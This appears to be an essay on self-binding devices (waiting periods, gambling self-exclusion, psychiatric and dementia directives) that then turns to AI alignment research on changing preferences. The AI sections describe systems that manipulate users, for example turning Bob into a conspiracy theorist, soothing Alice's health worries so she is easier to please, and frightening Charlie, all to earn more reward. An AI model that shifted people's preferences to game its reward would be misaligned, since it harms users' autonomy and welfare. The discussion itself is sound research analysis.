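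Consumer law often avoids this problem by letting people have the goods while they decide. Under the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive, someone who buys a sofa online usually has fourteen days after delivery to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. The same right covers most doorstep sales, where a persuasive salesman may have made the buyer want the goods.

A withdrawal right gives weaker protection than a waiting period to people who put things off, because the buyer keeps the sofa if she does nothing, whereas a customer who does nothing after a waiting period doesn't get the product. Owning the sofa may also make her value it more, as owning a mug did for the people in the mug experiment. But the right is almost no burden to a contented buyer, and it lets her judge the sofa at home. A withdrawal right can't help the boy, because he can't return a tattoo.

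### A few days before collecting a gun

American gun laws provide the best evidence on whether short delays change what people do. Where a waiting period applies, a buyer typically waits two to seven days to collect a gun. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, traced every change in waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change elsewhere over the same years. This removes the effect of fixed differences between states and of anything that affected the whole country equally. They also adjusted for poverty, income, alcohol consumption and the age of the population, among other things. Waiting periods were associated with 17 per cent fewer gun homicides and 7 to 11 per cent fewer gun suicides.

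States that choose to adopt a waiting period may be changing in other ways that reduce violence, so Luca and colleagues also studied the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait from February 1994 to November 1998. Nineteen states had a new waiting period only because of this law. Gun homicides again fell by 17 per cent, and gun suicides by 6 per cent. The Act also required background checks, so the researchers had to separate the two effects statistically.

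The suicide figures are more relevant here than the homicide figures, because preventing homicides is a good reason for the law but not a paternalistic one. However, the suicide figures are less secure. The effect on suicides did not hold up when Luca and colleagues allowed each state its own long-term trend. Some of their estimates also suggested that suicides by other methods rose, partly offsetting the fall in gun suicides.

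Later research has supported the suicide result more than the homicide one. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) found that purchase delays, including those caused by licensing, were associated with 2 to 5 per cent fewer firearm suicides, with no significant rise in other suicides and no significant change in homicides. *Do Gun‐Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (Arnold and Priestley, 2025) used county records from 1991 to 2019 and found that waiting periods were associated with about 5 per cent fewer firearm suicides and 2 per cent fewer suicides overall. Counties within 50 miles of a state without a waiting period showed no significant reduction. That is what we would expect if the delay itself saves lives, since people there can avoid it by driving across the border.

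The largest estimate is also the hardest to believe. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, report a 12 per cent fall in firearm suicides, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people. But they also report a fall of 14.4 per 100,000 among white people, who make up most of the population, which would imply a far larger overall fall. When states repealed their waiting periods, firearm suicides rose by 4.5 per cent and other suicides by 12.6 per cent. A law about buying guns should not affect other suicides more than gun suicides, so something else was probably changing in those states.

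RAND, an American research organisation, has reviewed this field repeatedly, with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. In *Amid shifting legal and political landscapes*, published by the foundation, RAND researchers rate the evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides as moderate. That rating seems about right. Across the studies, a modest fall in suicides is more believable than any particular estimate of its size.

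Death records can't show which people changed their minds. Luca and colleagues suggest that a delay in buying a gun may outlast a person's anger or suicidal impulse, but it may also deter some people from trying to buy one. The delay doesn't help someone who already owns a gun.

A few days' delay can also cause serious harm. Suppose a woman wants a gun because her former partner has threatened her. Her wish is not impulsive, and she may be in the most danger this week. The law could exempt her, but an official would then have to judge her reasons, which is what the waiting period was meant to avoid.

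### Wishes to die that pass

Long-term follow-up of people who have survived a suicidal crisis gives more direct evidence that a wish to die can pass. In 2002, David Owens and colleagues reviewed ninety studies of people who had harmed themselves, most of whom had been treated in hospital. After more than nine years, around 7 per cent had died by suicide, so more than nine in ten had not.

Some of these people had never wanted to die, and others may have gone on wanting to. Many had treatment and support, so time alone may not explain why they survived. The figure of 7 per cent is also far above the rate in the general population, so survivors need continuing help after the immediate danger is over. But if such wishes were usually settled, many more of these people would have died. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues,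 2021) quotes a person with bipolar disorder who often came out of an episode "extraordinarily grateful" to be alive, despite having been convinced during each episode that the wish to die was a true desire.

We can't directly apply these findings to a terminally ill patient who asks a doctor for help to die. Her crisis will not pass in the same way, and she may have held the same view for years. Laws on assisted dying still often require a delay, because death is irreversible and she might be asking in despair after bad news.

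Canada and California have shortened or removed the waiting period for assisted death when patients are near death. Canada's 2016 law normally required ten clear days between the request and the assisted death. Since 2021 it has required no waiting period if the patient's natural death is reasonably foreseeable. In other cases, the assessment must normally take at least 90 days. California requires the patient to make two spoken requests, and since 2022 the minimum time between them has been 48 hours instead of fifteen days.

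For a woman with two weeks to live, a fifteen-day wait can amount to a refusal. She may die in the way she hoped to avoid, or lose the ability to consent before the period ends. Someone who might live for decades loses far more by dying if the wish would have passed, which supports Canada's longer period. But that person may also be in constant pain, and if the wish is settled, 90 days is a long time to suffer in order to prove it.

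### Putting money on a later choice

A waiting period applies to everyone, but self-binding is voluntary. A smoker who binds herself has already said which of her preferences she would rather act on. Goodin's officials would have to work that out from her failed attempts to quit.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested such an arrangement with 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered a randomly chosen group of them a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Customers then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money of those who passed and gave the money of those who failed to charity. The average customer deposited about 550 pesos ($11), which was roughly 20 per cent of a month's income and about the cost of six months of cigarettes.

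Eleven per cent of the smokers offered the account signed up. The researchers gave a surprise test a year after the offer, when nobody had money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, an increase of more than a third. This comparison includes everyone who turned the account down, so the difference isn't just because keener people signed up.

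The deposits probably do not explain the whole effect. In the largest part of the trial, 18.7 per cent of the people tested in the offer group passed, compared with 13.7 per cent of those tested in the control group. The pass rate among signers was 23.7 per cent, but they made up only about an eighth of the people tested in the offer group, so their better results explain little more than one of the five percentage points. The rest of the difference came from people who had declined the offer, 18.1 per cent of whom passed. Giné and colleagues suggest that just knowing about the account may have made quitting seem more possible. Chance could also explain some of the gap, which was only marginally significant.

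Someone also visited most signers each week to collect deposits. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the visits and how much from the money. Take-up was 12 per cent when the bank offered collection and 4 per cent when it didn't.

Sixty-six per cent of the people who opened an account failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. They may have been too optimistic, since 74 per cent of those who opened an account had expected to quit within six months, compared with 48 per cent of those who declined. The people who failed had made fewer and smaller deposits, which limited their losses. Letting smokers choose how much to deposit protects those who are overconfident, but it also lets them deposit too little to keep themselves from smoking.

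### Shutting oneself out of gambling

Self-exclusion gives a gambler a firmer barrier. In Great Britain, she can register with a scheme called GAMSTOP and have every licensed online gambling company block her for six months, a year or five years, and she can't cancel early. Someone who tells an AI assistant to refuse her own later requests is trying to do much the same thing.

The barrier covers only companies that belong to the scheme, so a determined gambler can get around it by using an unlicensed overseas site. She can also use a friend's account, or walk into a betting shop if she hasn't joined a separate scheme for those. Gun laws have a similar weakness near state borders.

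A barrier that she can get around can still help, because finding a way around it takes time and the craving may pass while she looks. But if the craving lasts, she may end up on an unlicensed site that offers less protection than the companies she excluded herself from. Self-exclusion probably works best for people whose urges are brief, and those with the most persistent urges may need treatment or control of their bank accounts as well.

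### Asking to be overruled

Self-exclusion only makes companies refuse to serve a person, but a self-binding directive in psychiatry allows clinicians to treat a patient by force. While she is well, a woman with a severe illness that comes and goes instructs them to override her refusal of treatment in a future episode. People also call these directives Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

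Gergel and colleagues surveyed 932 people in Britain who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and depression. They asked whether it was a good idea for people to state that they wanted their advance plans respected even if they no longer agreed with those plans during an episode. Seventy-seven per cent said definitely or probably yes, 10 per cent said no, and the rest were unsure.

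The survey may overstate support. Only 5.61 per cent of a charity's mailing list completed it or a parallel survey for carers. Those who explained their answers were mostly white British, female and well educated. The question also began by saying that some people thought such a statement was a good idea. Even so, many respondents knew what they were agreeing to. Among supporters who gave reasons, 63 per cent had been in hospital for their mental health and 36 per cent had been detained there.

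Of the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 89 per cent said that illness distorted their thinking. They described a change in their ability to decide that they recognised from previous episodes, and did not argue only that they had held their preferences for longer when well. If clinicians apply the directive only after a patient has lost that ability, it is a form of soft paternalism, and one the patient has consented to in advance.

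Of the 65 people who rejected the idea and gave reasons, 40 per cent said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. One said that mania made them happy and productive, and that their most destructive behaviour came with depression. Others feared that they would change their minds while well and forget to update the document. These objections matter because the clinician has to decide when the directive applies. If he acts too early, he forces treatment on someone who has calmly changed her mind, but if he waits until her illness is beyond doubt, she may already have lost her job or be in danger.

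The Netherlands has had legal provisions for self-binding directives since 2008 and updated them in 2020, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* reports that a comparison of three European countries by Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) found support for directives and little worry that they would increase coercion or rest on outdated consent. But King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* reports that researchers who reviewed 50 articles still see a need for pilot projects, with independent review and proper assessment of patients' capacity to decide.

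The evidence is better for psychiatric advance statements in general. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses in which such statements reduced involuntary commitments by 25 and 23 per cent. However, most of these statements contain no request for doctors to override a refusal. Fewer commitments would also be a poor measure of whether self-binding works, since someone who signs a self-binding directive may be asking to be committed earlier.

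### The contented patient

A person with bipolar disorder usually recovers from an episode and can then cancel her directive, but a person with advanced dementia won't recover and so can never review hers. Her preferences also come in the opposite order from those in the case that worried Goodin, where a girl has a hasty preference to smoke now and may form a considered one later. The dementia patient formed her considered preference years ago, and following it would override the simpler preference she has now.

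The standard example is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) discussed her in *Life's Dominion*. He imagined that, while well, she had signed a directive that if she developed dementia, she should not be treated for any other life-threatening illness. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

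Dworkin thought doctors should follow the directive. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, explains that Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest. Margo has an experiential interest in pleasant days. She also has critical interests in whatever makes her life genuinely better, such as achievement, close relationships and living up to her ideals. These depend partly on her convictions, because Dworkin held that such things improve a person's life only if she endorses them. Once she could no longer form a view of her life as a whole, he relied on the view she had held before. If she believed that years of dependence would spoil the life she had made, keeping her alive harms her critical interests, however much she enjoys her days now.

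The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that a patient's interests depend on what she can still experience and care about. On this view, breaking the directive doesn't harm Margo, because she can no longer understand the ideal behind it, but withholding antibiotics would deprive her of a life she enjoys. Dresser also observed that people may be too pessimistic about life with dementia. Healthy people made a similar mistake when they rated life on dialysis lower than the patients did.

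Dresser's view gives a clear answer about Margo but is less convincing in less dramatic cases. Franklin-Hall describes a Mr Amato, who walks around his care home half undressed. He doesn't mind, and the staff find it easiest to ignore. But he used to regard privacy and propriety as essential to living with dignity. If only his present attitudes count, his children can't say that dressing him is good for him unless it makes him warmer or happier. The same view implies that destroying the manuscript of the last book by an author with dementia wouldn't harm him if he had forgotten writing it.

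The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska thought that a patient can have authority over her present interests without being able to see her life as a whole. In 1999 she argued that the patient need only value something, meaning that the patient can give some reason why it is good and recognise that she could be wrong about it. Jaworska later lowered the standard to caring, which is lasting emotional attention to something that matters to the person. On this view, if Margo cares about her painting or the people who visit her, doctors should go by what she cares about now, and her directive has no force. They should consult her earlier values only after she has lost the ability to care about anything.

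Franklin-Hall finds it strange that, on Jaworska's view, an old value can stop mattering and then matter again. He imagines a Ms Bell, who always wanted to keep her heirlooms in the family but at 85 enjoys giving them to neighbours. Because she still cares about making people happy, Jaworska's view implies that her old wish no longer bears on her interests. If she can't care about anything at 88, the wish becomes relevant again. When Ms Bell is 85, her daughter could then foresee that keeping the heirlooms will become good for her in three years. It would be odd for the importance of the heirlooms to depend on whether Ms Bell still cared about something unrelated.

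### Changing one's mind and losing it

Franklin-Hall instead asks whether the person has revised each particular value. Normally, a person's present values replace her earlier ones because she has made up her mind again, even if she drifted from the old view without noticing. She is answerable for the change, meaning that it makes sense to ask her why her mind changed. For example, a contented husband who once wanted to stay a bachelor may find his old outlook alien but can still see its appeal.

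A patient who can no longer understand her old value hasn't rejected it. Franklin-Hall quotes Dennis McKerlie's remark that such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". The old value remains her last real judgement on the subject and gives her what Franklin-Hall calls an enduring interest. This interest doesn't cancel her present concerns. If a scholar with dementia has forgotten his unfinished book but loves having his family around him, acting in his interests may mean both getting the book published and arranging visits.

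This is also a better reason to respect an earlier preference than how long it lasted. Franklin-Hall imagines a permanently unconscious man who wanted for decades to be kept alive whatever happened, but changed his mind a year before he lost consciousness. If duration decided the matter, doctors should keep him alive, even though he had rejected that choice when he was last able to think about it.

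Franklin-Hall sets life-and-death cases aside, but his account suggests asking why Margo refused treatment in her directive. If she expected to be frightened and miserable, her prediction was wrong, and the directive should count for much less. If she thought a life without memory or independence was wrong for her even if she enjoyed it, her contentment doesn't show that she was mistaken, and both her old conviction and her present pleasure matter.

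Franklin-Hall would weigh them by imagining Margo as she was just before her illness, watching herself now and knowing that she was about to become the person she saw. She might be moved by how happy she looked and ask for the antibiotics, or she might say that this was exactly what she had wanted to avoid. Her family may have a good idea which she would say, but they could easily mistake their own opinion for hers.

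### When a device gets the person wrong

The devices differ in how much they leave to other people and in who pays for a mistake.

| Device | Who decides | What the person can undo | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | She does, after the delay | Her request, until the delay ends | A settled wish has to wait, or a passing one outlasts the delay |
| Withdrawal right | She does, after delivery | The purchase, for a limited time | She keeps something she won't want |
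| Deposit contract or self-exclusion | She does, in advance | Usually nothing until the term ends | She loses money or a harmless pleasure |
| Self-binding directive | She does while well, and clinicians decide when it applies | The directive, once she is well again | She undergoes forced treatment after a sound refusal |
| Dementia directive | She does before the illness, and others interpret it | Nothing, once she can't understand it | She loses a life she enjoys or lives one she had rejected |

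Waiting periods and withdrawal rights need the least justification, because the person makes the final decision herself and nobody has to decide which of her selves is the real one. Losing a deposit staked on quitting smoking is more painful, but the smoker chose the stake and can try again. With a self-binding directive, other people have to judge the person's state of mind while she is objecting. The best safeguard is that she will probably recover and can then tell them whether they were right.

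Margo will never be able to tell anyone whether her doctors chose wrongly. If they wrongly give her antibiotics, she lives for months or years in a way she had rejected but doesn't mind, whereas if they wrongly withhold them, she loses the rest of a life she was enjoying. This difference favours treatment when her directive is vague, or when she seems to have written it out of fear of suffering she doesn't have.

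But if doctors always preferred the mistake that kept her alive, they would never follow a directive that refused life-saving treatment. A directive that refuses antibiotics "even if I seem happy" is different, because Margo would have foreseen her contentment and refused treatment anyway. Doctors who treated her would have to argue that her present happiness matters more than her considered judgement about her own life, since they could not claim to be correcting her prediction. They would also have to defend that argument openly to the people who knew her when she wrote the directive.

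## Which of a person's changing preferences an AI system could optimise

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the computer scientist Micah Carroll and his colleagues ask which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve when those preferences change. They give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and help her order fast food.

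Alice has tried to bind herself, as a gambler does through GAMSTOP, but nobody has settled what her assistant should do when she changes her mind. It could respect her earlier preference and keep refusing to order the food, or respect her current one and order it.

The assistant could also change what Alice wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine that its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and that soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than urging her to eat well. The assistant therefore plays down her worries and goes along with her eating burgers. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

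### Why one fixed reward function gives no answer

Developers commonly train an AI system to collect as much reward as possible under a reward function, a rule that scores each thing the system might do. To make the function represent Alice's preferences, they have to learn it from her at a particular time. On the day she sees her doctor, she might give a salad 5 and a burger −5. A month later, after a long shift, she might reverse the scores. A fixed function can contain either set of scores, or their average, but it gives the developers no reason to prefer one day's scores to the other's.

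The same is true of systems that learn from the ratings of paid annotators. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the result as a static snapshot, because the ratings stay fixed after developers collect them while users keep changing.

If developers fix this by making the score depend on Alice's state of mind, so that a burger scores 5 whenever she wants one, they have already decided that what she wants at each moment should govern that moment. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward function can express any rule for scoring a whole course of events, provided that it can take into account everything that has happened so far. The developers could therefore write a function that favours her first request, her latest one or some mixture, but they would still have to choose the rule themselves.

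### A model in which the scores can change

To compare possible rules, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions that happen one step at a time. They call their version a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. It has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world, such as what Alice has in her fridge.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
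- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action.
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the reward for one step as judged from θ. Every θ has its own reward function.

The ordinary model has only one reward function, and nothing the system does can alter it. In the new model, the system's actions can change the person as well as the world. Each θ can also score steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. Just after seeing her doctor, Alice can give a low score to a burger she will eat next month, even though she will want it then. Hare would have called this a now-for-then preference.

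The model does not distinguish temporary from settled values of θ. A new θ could reflect a lasting change in preferences, temporary hunger or a corrected mistake. Carroll and colleagues treat a person's reward function as what the best available learning method would infer from her in a given state, and they point out that existing methods do not separate preferences from cravings and errors.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is best by a given set of preferences, θ, if no other policy has a higher expected total score, using θ to score every step. A case is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every θ the person could come to have. Without this ambiguity, a system could follow a policy that is best by all of them. Alice's case is ambiguous because refusing burgers is best by her earlier preferences and ordering them is best by her later ones.

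### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if it showed them and has his original outlook if it did nothing. The table gives his scores for one step.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original preferences | 10 | −100 |
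| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Three steps of doing nothing total 30 under his original preferences and −300 under his altered ones. Three steps of conspiracy theories total −300 and 300 respectively. No policy is best under both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the developers score each step by what Bob prefers at that step, then add up the scores. The sum is called the real-time reward. It resembles what a recommender system maximises if its developers train it to collect clicks over time, since each click reflects what the user wants when he clicks. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still has his original preferences when he sees it. The next two score 100 each, because by then the system has changed his preferences. The total is 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing, so the policy that maximises this reward is to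 convert him.

If the original Bob should have given a far lower score to a change he dreads, then the altered Bob would have the same reason to raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

The result also depends on how we compare the two Bobs' scores, as it did for Ann's two later selves. If we divide all the altered Bob's scores by ten, he still makes the same choices, but each later conspiracy theory adds only 10. Doing nothing also adds 10 a step, so the system can never make up for the loss on the first step.

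Real-time reward can even favour something that every version of a person opposes. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a man in his original state gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, he gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. In both states he would rather be left alone, but he scores both options higher after being influenced. Over three steps, the highest-scoring policy is to influence him twice and then stop, which totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, whereas leaving him alone throughout totals 15.

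Carroll and his colleagues count this against real-time reward, because it overrides a judgement that all the man's selves share. Bykvist accepts a similar result for Clara, who must choose between a city and a village. But he asks only which life would be better for her, and his answer does not give anyone the authority to move her.

### Holding people to their first preferences

Another option is to score every step by the person's initial preferences. A system that ignores her later preferences seems to have nothing to gain from changing them. This approach works for Bob, since doing nothing is the best policy by his original preferences.

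But it works only because Bob isn't a conspiracy theorist at the start. If he is already one when the developers learn his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow recovered, the system would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot whose developers learned a user's preferences while he endorsed his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Relearning his preferences every month might not free him, because if the chatbot has kept him from changing, he may give the same answers again.

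A cooking video game shows how maximising real-time reward can fail by pushing a person to change preferences, and maximising initial reward can fail by preventing a change. A robot helps a player who at first enjoys only delivering finished soups but comes to enjoy any task more by doing it. Each soup needs three onions, so a player who likes handling onions can get more reward. To maximise real-time reward, the robot could block the plates until he gave up and started on the onions. To maximise initial reward, it would try to keep him from putting an onion in a pot, in case he began to like it.

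Even a system that serves only initial preferences can have a reason to change a person. Carroll and colleagues give the admittedly implausible example of Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If an assistant makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, he will drink two. By his original preferences, his score rises from −1 to 0, because two units is what he wanted. By his new preferences, the same result scores −5, because he is anxious and still misses his target. Carroll and colleagues also adapt Parfit's story of the poet to make this point.

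### How far ahead the system looks

Converting Bob yields more total reward than doing nothing only over three or more steps. Over one step, influencing him scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10, and over two steps the totals are 0 and 20. The developers might therefore protect him by shortening the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward.

A short horizon rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to achieve. It also discourages influence that lowers reward at first and raises it later. The longer the horizon, the less that early loss matters. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for simple cases with two cognitive states and no way back from the altered one. If the person would yield more reward per step on average after the change, a system that maximises real-time reward will change her once its horizon is long enough. The same is true in Bob's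 example. Even if his first exposure scored −10,000, by the 113th step the system would have earned more total reward than if it had left him unchanged.

However, a short horizon can also leave out the later harms of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that optimises only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But with a longer horizon, a recommender system might also learn that it gets more reward from addicted users.

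Developers can't always find a safe planning horizon by steadily lengthening or shortening it. In one case that Carroll and colleagues constructed, the system can't influence the person's preferences over one step, and influencing them isn't worthwhile over two to five. Influence is the best policy over six to fifteen steps, but is no longer worthwhile at sixteen.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. In 2016 YouTube chose videos by how long it predicted the user's whole session would last. If developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the sessions it produces, under ideal conditions it will end up choosing as though it had planned the whole session, even though it may appear short-sighted because it picks one video at a time.

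### Hindsight, natural change and doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table below, r(t, θ) is the score for step t under cognitive state θ. The person's cognitive state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θₕ at the end. For every objective except the last, the system picks the policy with the highest expected value. The right-hand column shows what happens over three steps if Bob begins with his original preferences.

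| Objective | What the system maximises | What it does with Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ r(t, θₜ) | Converts him |
| Initial reward | Σₜ r(t, θ₀) | Nothing |
| Myopic reward | r(t, θₜ), for the current step only | Nothing |
| Final reward | Σₜ r(t, θₕ) | Converts him |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ p(t, θ) r(t, θ), where p(t, θ) is the chance that he would be in θ at step t without the system | Nothing |
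| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ r(t, θₜ), using only policies that leave θ to change as it would have anyway | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ r(t, θ*), for one chosen θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No total. Every θ must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing, and no other such policy may be better by one θ without being worse by another | Nothing |

A system with myopic reward optimises only the immediate reward from each step. This is appealing because the system gains nothing by changing people's preferences now to earn more reward later. But myopic reward still allows clickbait and makes the system less capable.

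Final reward judges everything by the person's last preferences, which seems sensible because people often understand their own wants better as time passes. But it gives earlier preferences no weight, and the system can choose which preferences it is judged by, because it can change the person. In Bob's case a single step is enough. If the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates that step 100, whereas if it does nothing, he stays as he was and rates that 10. The same problem arises when officials nudge Daniel into adopting and then cite his gratitude.

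Natural shifts reward uses the preferences the person would have had without the system. This lets her views develop instead of locking her into her first ones. But it can't help her do better than she would have done alone. The girl who starts smoking at seventeen would probably have become addicted without any AI system, so this objective would count her later cravings in full. It can still lead a system to influence her if the preferences she would have had anyway favour that influence.

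Under constrained real-time reward, the system may not influence the person at all, and within that limit it optimises for whatever the person wants at each moment. This is often too strict. Because θ includes beliefs and emotions, a tutor that followed the rule would not be allowed to make a pupil enjoy algebra. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the rule allows the system only to do nothing.

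ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable, allows influence if none of the person's possible selves would be worse off by their own scores. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that being stuck is worst, so a system may encourage either career. Bob's original self would object to any influence, so the system has to leave him alone.

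The rule is harder to apply to Alice because someone has to decide what counts as doing nothing. If it means not placing the order, the assistant may always refuse her. If it means leaving her as she would be without an assistant, she would presumably ring the restaurant herself, so refusing to help is not obviously neutral.

### Telling the system which preferences are settled

Privileged reward comes closest to an instruction to serve settled preferences. The developers choose one cognitive state, θ*, and use its scores to evaluate every step. If they treat Alice's earlier wish to eat well as settled, the assistant gives no weight to her later craving for a burger and refuses to satisfy it.

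Developers have to choose θ*, the preferences the system optimises, on grounds that the model doesn't supply. Carroll and colleagues show why with the example of Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch with her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired, she values being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. Once energised, she values being left alone at −100 and being nudged at 100, and she wants to be nudged even at times when she will be too tired to agree.

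Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would have some sympathy for nudging Diana. Yet the two cases have the same numbers, the same available actions and the same pattern of change. Any rule that uses only these will treat Bob and Diana alike, so if they deserve different treatment, it will be wrong for one of them.

Defining the settled preferences as those that persist without the system's intervention does not help, because that rule selects both the original Bob, as most people would want, and the Diana who stays on the couch. We might instead ask which preferences Diana would hold after informed and calm reflection, and perhaps she would side with her energised self. But the model does not contain that information, and she may have good reasons for wanting to rest.

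A system can also control how long a preference lasts. If it keeps showing Bob conspiracy theories, his altered preferences will last as long as it keeps doing so. Developers who told a system to serve whichever preferences lasted longest would give it an incentive to prolong the ones that are easiest to satisfy.

One objection is that Bob and Diana look alike only because the model leaves out the facts that distinguish them, and that developers should add those facts. Carroll and colleagues agree that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but they doubt that anyone could record every relevant fact about a person. A system that recommends content all day will encounter many cases like Bob's and Diana's, involving hobbies, holidays and politics, and nobody can settle each one in advance.

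Even after choosing θ*, the developers need its scores. If Alice orders a burger, she may prefer burgers, or she may prefer to eat well and have given in to temptation. Carroll and colleagues cite work showing that, in general, nobody can learn people's biases just by observing what they do. The developers also can't ask Alice when she is fully informed, impartial and calm, because they have no way to put her in that state. But they can get the kind of evidence a careful friend would use, such as how long she has wanted to eat well and whether the wish returns after each lapse.

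The developers must also limit the means the system may use. Even if they give priority to Charlie's original wish to drink two units of water, the system's best policy is still to frighten him into aiming for three.

### Limits on how far a system may change someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, which builds on the work of Carroll and his colleagues, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that ParetoUD is too cautious, since doing nothing always passes its test and would often be the only recommendation. They also think influence on preferences is unavoidable, so they try to limit it rather than ban it.

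They divide preferences into layers, which run from momentary wants through practical goals and a person's sense of who she is to her broad values. On their proposal, a system would try to improve her well-being over the whole time she uses it, within five limits:

- It must keep conflict between the layers below a set level.
- Her final self must be reasonably content with how things went.
- Her preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
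- Her factual beliefs must not become less accurate.
- If the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on false beliefs distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, which the scores alone could not do. Conspiracy theories would presumably make Bob's beliefs less accurate, whereas a run would not mislead Diana. The other limits are less helpful here. Requiring the final self's approval does not protect Bob, because his final self is content. A tight limit on how far a person's preferences may move would protect him, but it might also keep the trainer from getting Diana off the couch.

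For Alice, the limit on false beliefs would stop the assistant from telling her that burgers are harmless, but it would not settle what the assistant should do if she knew the facts and still wanted one. Kanwal and Tran hope that a system could help her align her everyday choices with her deeper commitments. But their formula measures only how much the layers disagree, so a system could satisfy it just as well by persuading her, without lying, to care less about her health.

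Kanwal and Tran leave open how large each limit should be and which baseline to use. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for addiction, where a person may need help to change. They also accept that someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements.

Another approach is to divide satisfaction among a person's selves. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes a proposal by Klassen and colleagues to judge how satisfied several parties are over a whole course of events, instead of after each response. If we treated Alice's selves as the parties, the assistant might refuse burgers during the week and order one on Saturday. That seems a sensible compromise between two selves who would both have existed without the assistant's influence. The approach would work poorly for Bob, because the system could entitle a conspiracy theorist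 to a share of the satisfaction simply by turning Bob into one.

### Norms for an assistant

All of these proposals begin with a person's preferences and look for a better way to combine or restrict them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system should not aim to satisfy a person's preferences as far as possible. One reason is that it is unclear what this would mean once her preferences change, or differ between contexts. They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a single score can't represent values that a person is unable to trade off against each other.

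They accept that learning a reward function can work for a narrow task in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. They argue that a general assistant should instead follow the norms that suit its role and aim at the ideal of a good assistant. They also think everyone with a relevant stake should help negotiate those norms.

A good human assistant would probably remind Alice of what she had asked him to do and check that she meant to cancel it, rather than add up scores to decide. Whatever he did next, he would not spend weeks talking her out of her worries to make her easier to please. A norm against doing so would rule out the AI's worst option without requiring a comparison of the earlier Alice's horror with the later Alice's contentment.

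Norms can also treat authority separately from welfare. An assistant could have good evidence that Alice will regret the burger without having permission to block the order, just as Howard's sister is not allowed to move his savings. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences, so a norm could require the assistant to refuse a request. For instance, people might agree that an assistant should keep a gambler off betting sites because she asked it to and the losses can be ruinous.

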